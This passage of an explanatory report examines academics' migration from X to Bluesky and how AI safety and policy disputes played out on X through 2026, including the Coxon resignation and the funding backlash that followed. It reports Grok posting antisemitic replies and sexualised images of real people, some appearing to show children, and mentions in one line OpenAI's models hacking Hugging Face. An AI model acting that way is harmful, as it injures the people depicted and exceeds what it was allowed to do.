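*Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky* (Shiffman and Wester) reports a survey of 813 scientists, science educators and communicators, which suggests that many of them abandoned X altogether. About 40% had deleted their accounts, 48% had kept them but used them much less or not at all, and 11% still used X actively. Three-quarters of those who had used Twitter for professional networking said it had become much less useful for that purpose.

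The survey's method favoured people who had left Twitter. David Shiffman had already advised scientists to abandon Twitter, and he recruited respondents through his own accounts on the two platforms, with help from other well-followed scientists. Respondents had to have used Twitter and be using Bluesky at the time, so the survey excluded scientists who had stayed only on X.

Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, avoided this problem by starting with a list of 276,431 academics on Twitter. They used software to look for the same people among 16.7 million Bluesky accounts. By December 2024, 18% of the academics had joined Bluesky. Of those who joined, 18.6% had deleted their X accounts by early 2025, less than half the rate in Shiffman's survey, and most were still active on both platforms. Quelle and colleagues think these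 academics used both as a precaution against further trouble at X.

An academic's chance of joining Bluesky roughly doubled in the day after a contact joined, then returned to normal within a week. To check that people were influencing one another and not just reacting to the same news, the researchers used a court's suspension of X in Brazil on 30 August 2024. Academics in other countries who followed several Brazilians became more likely to join Bluesky than those who followed none. Researchers whose community mostly stays on X would experience less of this influence.

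Posts that link to research also shifted toward Bluesky. In March 2025, Bluesky for the first time had more posts than X about papers published that year, although X still had many more research posts overall. Digital Science, which tracks mentions of research, made the count for Times Higher Education's *X’s dominance ‘over’ as Bluesky becomes new hub for research* (2025). *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (2025), a later study of almost 15,000 publications, found that scholarly discussion had become "genuinely distributed" between the two platforms, according to Times Higher Education's *X’s Altmetric hegemony ‘ending’, with Bluesky ‘clear alternative’* (2025). The study covered three multidisciplinary journals and four in library and information science, so it is weak evidence about AI, where researchers usually announce their work as preprints or conference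 papers.

### Computer scientists compared with other academics

Quelle and colleagues broke down their results for 276,431 academics by field, which makes their study the best available evidence on whether AI researchers were slower to move.

| Field | Joined Bluesky by December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Arts and humanities | 31.3% |
| Social sciences | 26.8% |
| All academics in the study | 18% |
| Engineering and computer science | 15.7% |
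| Physical sciences | 14.6% |
| Medicine and health | 13.3% |

Engineers and computer scientists joined at half the rate of humanities scholars, but slightly more often than physicists or medical researchers. The figures group AI researchers with other computer scientists and engineers. They also leave out many of the most prominent members of AI Twitter, such as company founders and laboratory staff who are not established academics.

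However, posting about AI was among the three strongest predictors of joining Bluesky, along with posting about Twitter and about affirmative action, even after the researchers accounted for people's fields and how much they tweeted. But people who post about AI include its critics as well as its builders, and a historian who objects to chatbots may have had more reason to leave a platform that Musk owned than an engineer who trains them.

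### The dataset of one million posts

On 26 November 2024, three weeks after the election, a developer at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published a collection of one million Bluesky posts, including their text, metadata and descriptions of attached images. The developer had gathered the posts from Bluesky's public feed, known as the firehose, and prohibited using them to build bots, generate fake content or extract personal information.

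Many Bluesky users were furious and accused the developer of theft and privacy violations, and some sent death threats. The developer withdrew the dataset within 12 hours and apologised for the lack of transparency and consent. Users also added Hugging Face staff and others who discussed AI to blocklists, which are shared lists that let people mute or block many accounts at once. Yan, an AI practitioner who found himself on one of these lists, describes the events in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*.

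The objectors mainly argued that they had not consented. They had posted for other people to read, and did not think this gave a stranger permission to package their words for training AI. Some were artists and writers, and one objector said that many artists had joined Bluesky to keep their work away from AI companies. X's new terms, which explicitly allowed AI training on users' posts, had taken effect eleven days earlier. Other objectors posted adult material, and Yan suggests that they feared losing the ability to delete it. Anyone who had downloaded the dataset could keep a post after its author removed it from Bluesky.

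Yan replies that the posts were public, that Bluesky deliberately offered them to everyone, and that such datasets help researchers study moderation and social behaviour. Others in the AI community pointed out that a million posts is a tiny amount of text for training a language model. Six months earlier, researchers had published a dataset of 235 million posts by more than 4 million users. These are good reasons to think that the million-post dataset did little additional harm, but they don't address the objection about consent, because someone who lets anyone read a post hasn't necessarily agreed to every later use of it.

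Within a day other developers published larger collections, one with two million posts and another with 20 million. Bluesky suspended the first of these developers and then restored the account. Yan began compiling a list of abusive anti-AI accounts for others to block. One user on the list showed it to roughly 20,000 followers, and strangers then sent Yan hostile replies, even to a Thanksgiving message.

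### Who stayed on X

Several AI practitioners told Yan that the dispute had put them off Bluesky. One had hoped it would become "the next data twitter" but was now taking a break from it. Another said Hugging Face's employees and researchers were the only people who had really moved there. Yan decided to use both platforms because the AI community was on both.

These comments come from people who were angry or upset, and Yan chose which ones to quote. They show that the dispute discouraged some AI practitioners, but not how many. In 2026, Axios still described X as the AI community's group chat, which suggests that Bluesky had not replaced it. Nobody has published a count of AI researchers who stayed, so the claim that most did is based on testimony like this and on the modest figure for engineers and computer scientists.

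Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies AI's effects on society and directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, told Times Higher Education in April 2025 that Bluesky was increasingly serving as researchers' main meeting place. Claes de Vreese, a professor of AI and society at the University of Amsterdam, said that "for most scholars, X is history", but he did not think Bluesky had yet become the central space for research.

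The two groups may simply have had different colleagues. Social scientists and humanities scholars, who include many of the academics studying AI's social harms, joined Bluesky far more often than computer scientists did. If these scholars also posted less on X, readers there would have seen fewer of AI's academic critics but nearly as many of its engineers as before, even if X had never changed how it ranks posts.

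## How disputes about AI safety and policy ran on X

AI researchers and executives had several large disputes on X between 2023 and 2026. X shows how many times it has displayed a post, but not how many of those views came from the For You feed's recommendations. It is therefore rarely possible to show that one of Musk's changes made a dispute bigger or angrier. The clearest exceptions are two scandals that began with posts by Grok.

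### 2023: the pause letter, e/acc and OpenAI's board

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the open letter asking laboratories to pause. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

Jess and Bayhan (2024), in *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, measured the reaction on Twitter. They searched for tweets that mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT together with a term such as "LLM" in the two weeks before and after 28 March, when the letter reached the main news outlets. The number of tweets containing "risk", "danger" or "harm" jumped that day and fell back to its usual level the next. Retweets of a few influential accounts made up much of the jump. The average tone stayed slightly positive, between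 0.02 and 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The search would have missed any tweet about the letter that named neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT, and word counts can't separate people who feared AI from people who mocked the fear. Musk signed the letter but did not tweet about it directly. The only platform change that clearly mattered here was the loss of free academic access, which Jess and Bayhan blamed for limiting their data to a single month.

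No major laboratory paused after the letter, and researchers who studied AI's existing harms objected that it gave too much attention to speculative ones. Bristow and colleagues think posts on social media helped make this quarrel more prominent. They say each side caricatured the other, dismissing language models as "spicy autocorrect" or concerns about bias as "pet issues", although both sides wanted regulation and distrusted the companies.

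Pseudonymous Twitter accounts started effective accelerationism in 2022, before the sale, and supporters added "e/acc" to their display names to show they belonged. In December 2023 Forbes identified the best-known account, Beff Jezos, as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. By then, pseudonymous users could buy a blue checkmark that increased their reach. Before the sale, Twitter would probably not have given them one. Nobody has measured how much paid verification helped the movement.

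On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in a post on X that evening and then posted his own account of how the board had broken the news. Employees reposted Altman's messages with heart emojis. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced on X that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, and hundreds of OpenAI's staff posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, posted that he deeply regretted it. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced on X that Altman would return.

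The posts let reporters and undecided colleagues watch the staff take sides, but Altman's supporters had stronger means of pressure. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. None of this depended on Musk's changes to X. Many accelerationists on X blamed the dismissal on effective altruism, an accusation that came back in 2026. The movement tries to calculate how to do the most good, and its donors fund much AI safety work.

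### 2024: SB 1047 and two meanings of "safety"

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write and follow safety plans to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The Center for AI Safety, run by xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Opponents warned on X that developers could go to prison, because an early version required statements to the state under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that nobody would be jailed for an honest mistake, and legislators later removed the perjury provision.

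Musk, who owns X and has its largest following, endorsed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in a post on 26 August 2024. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, and compared AI with other products that the state regulates because they may endanger the public. The legislature passed the bill within days, but the state senate had already approved an earlier version in May, so his post probably did not decide the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, partly because it targeted models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

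In June 2024 Axios reported that Musk had led an effort to redefine AI "safety" as removing the limits that companies put on offensive or prejudiced output. Companies had added these guardrails because their models learned from an internet full of hatred and falsehood. When the guardrails overcorrected, for instance by making an image generator draw America's founders as Black, conservatives took this as proof that the models were "woke". Musk told a conference in May 2024 that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth was politically incorrect.

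The two positions are compatible, since SB 1047 did not require anyone to filter offensive speech. They still made arguments on X harder to follow, because "AI safety" could now mean a law to prevent disasters or the removal of a chatbot's filters.

Others thought the catastrophe was too remote to discuss. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 and posted that the company had put products ahead of safety. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on X that researchers first needed some hint of how to design a system "smarter than a house cat". Axios said that Musk, although he advocated free speech, had limited users who criticised him or his companies.

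### 2025 and 2026: Grok's scandals and xAI's critics

In early July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's standing instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok's text replies and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

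xAI apologised on 12 July for what it called "horrific behavior". It blamed a change in the software around the model, which had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo posts by X's users, including extremist ones. If this explanation is right, Grok's integration into X mattered twice. Posts on X supplied the hateful material, and the reply feature published Grok's answers to everyone in the thread before any person had checked them. In a private chat window, the same failure would have reached one reader at a time.

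A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, and Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission. On 14 July, however, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic and Google.

xAI had meanwhile released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the document in which laboratories usually report their safety tests. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, posted that he had been reluctant to criticise a competitor but found xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless", while conceding that his own company's practices had problems too. Hendrycks answered on X that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The company published a model card in August, though nothing shows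 that the criticism prompted it.

Reporters found Barak's and Marks's posts on X and quoted them, so xAI had not simply removed them. Likes and view totals can't establish whether X showed the posts to fewer people unless one also knows how widely it would have shown them without restrictions.

A second scandal began around the end of December 2025. Users tagged Grok under photographs of women and asked it to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in the same threads. Some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued in 2023, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so the total covers much more than nudity.

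Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January 2026 X began letting only paying subscribers request images in replies. The British prime minister's office said this merely made creating unlawful images "a premium service". Five days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Other image generators could make such pictures, but X let users request them from Grok in the replies to a woman's own photograph, and let Grok post them there.

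### September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

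Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but kept working because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Coxon did not think private companies should make this decision alone.

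Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied on X the next day that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks also supported Coxon's account, and another colleague, Joe Benton, called it "broadly accurate".

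| Post | Views | When counted |
|---|---|---|
| Leike resigns from OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | September 2026 |
| Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours |
| Coxon resigns from Anthropic | 159 million | 10 September |
| Hubinger's reply to Coxon | 41 million | 10 September |
| Coxon's resignation, later count | 173 million | 25 September |

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the figures for the earlier resignations. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) gives the 10 September counts, and *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) gives the last figure. About 92% of the 173 million views came in the first two days.

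Some reports treated views as a count of people. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) stated that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts a view each time it displays a post, even if the same person has already seen it. If 173 million different people had seen the thread, they would have made up nearly a third of everyone who used X or Grok in a month.

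Lichtenberg found little in Coxon's argument that more senior researchers had not already said, so he looked to the audience to explain why the thread spread. Americans had turned against data centres early in 2026, and by September 64% of those surveyed thought building them rapidly was not good. He also described an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread both true and false warnings, and it can begin with something as arbitrary as the timing of a feed, so the thread's reach is not evidence that Coxon was right.

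The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, also thought the public was more willing to listen after breakthroughs in mathematics and after OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face that summer. He noted that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspected that Coxon had asked safety groups to amplify the thread. Lambert called this opportunistic coordination with the media and considered it normal for such an announcement. He thought nobody involved had expected the thread to spread so far.

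X's ranking may have contributed to the thread's reach. The thread attacked two of xAI's competitors, so Musk had a commercial reason to welcome it, but there is no evidence that X gave it special treatment. Criticism of a rival did not guarantee a large audience. Sharma had also resigned from Anthropic with a warning on X seven months earlier, and his post received far fewer views.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. Altman and Musk joined Amodei in supporting ways to "pace" the most advanced AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked for much the same in July, but the chief executives now had to discuss it in front of a far larger audience.

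Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon's concerns in support of a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The thread brought publicity to the bill but didn't prompt it, since Newton reports that Sanders and a colleague had announced it earlier that month.

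### The backlash and the money behind both sides

Some users attacked Coxon personally, searching his account's metadata for signs that he was not genuine. Others asked who had funded the alarm. Silicon Valley leaders had raised similar suspicions before. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some safety groups were serving their own interests or those of hidden billionaires. The next month Sacks posted on X that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who, according to Fortune (2025), traced more than $1 billion for work on AI's existential risks to a few effective altruist donors.

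The blogger Bass (2026) developed the argument in a long post on X on 14 September. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds Anthropic stock that Bass valued at $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. Bass wrote that the foundation is the main funder of a network that includes METR, which Amodei had proposed as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. The network therefore has more money to warn about AI and assess it if Anthropic prospers, and Bass concluded that METR could not be independent. LeCun reposted him, and the post had nearly 6 million views by 19 September, according to 爱范儿's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026).

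Other reporting supports part of this. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) found that Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker Moskovitz funds, had given $36 million to Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face hack. Stan also found that the next wave of such funding depended on two AI companies going public. In *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) described another nonprofit close to the safety movement paying for coverage of AI. These are conflicts of interest that readers of an evaluation should know about.

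Bass went further when he wrote that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll". A grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic stock is an indirect interest, not a salary. That interest could be a reason to oppose the campaign as well as to support it, because a strict pause could reduce the value of the stock that supposedly funds the campaign. A conflict of interest also does not show whether advanced AI is dangerous.

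The evidence about Coxon himself is thinner. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) reports that Coxon received $20,159 from a Good Ventures scholarship in 2022, before he worked on large language models, but admits that the exact figure is "online gossip" because the recipients' records no longer seem to be public. Goertzel, who is trying to build human-level AI, thinks Coxon already had his fears when he joined the laboratories, and says his alarm seems heartfelt. According to Goertzel, Coxon also left two months before his shares vested, and an old scholarship is a weak explanation for giving them up.

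Estimates of total spending vary too much to be useful without a breakdown. The Bull Moose Project put the donor network's spending at $5.9 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. That is almost six times Weiss-Blatt's figure. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, which could account for much of the difference. The Post article also quoted Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a pro-industry group that has wealthy backers too.

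Johnston raised the question of money about the critics themselves. Writing for Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog group he runs, he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his plan.

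Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen's firm or to political groups that the AI industry supports. Johnston also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, including some on the left who regard talk of catastrophe as marketing. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

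This is good evidence that well-connected people joined the backlash, but weak evidence that anyone organised it. Johnston chose the accounts because they were hostile, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such views were on X. He did not run the same analysis on safety advocates, who also have wealthy backers and whose posts must also have surged that week. Two major news events could lead dozens of people to post similar things at once without coordinating. Collecting 10,000 posts by safety advocates would have cost about $50 at X's July 2026 prices, and would have let him check whether the critics' behaviour was unusual.

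Johnston also has a side in the dispute, because he directs the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' conduct. OpenAI has sent the group subpoenas, as he discussed in Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*. A large announced budget also doesn't prove that a group has much influence. Innovation Council Action, one of the groups he named, claimed to have $100 million, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found a defunct political committee and a YouTube video that flopped.

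Shared wording and payments would be better evidence of coordination than timing, and Model Republic has looked for both. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found that more than a dozen conservative influencers had written suspiciously similar posts against limits on chip exports to China. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X whom companies or political groups had "likely" paid to promote articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no disclosure, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. These findings make it more plausible that part of the September backlash was paid for, but they don't show how many of Johnston's 10,000 posts were.

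The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* makes the more serious allegation that people connected to an industry-funded political committee ran anonymous accounts that attacked critics. The article does not independently confirm the claim, because the Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies and was relaying an investigation that the Midas Project had helped conduct.

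### The AI community's group chat

The week Coxon resigned, Axios wrote that two employees' posts had set off a news cycle about the dangers of AI, which showed why X still mattered. The platform was also attracting more of the industry's leaders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined in July with a post supporting open models, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had started posting again. Researchers at Chinese laboratories were using X to reach readers abroad. OpenAI had bought TBPN, a live technology show with a following on X, for a rumoured price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

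Axios compared this discussion to a group chat, and most of X's audience doesn't take part in it. In January 2026, X had about 125 million daily users on mobile devices, fewer than the 141.5 million on Threads.
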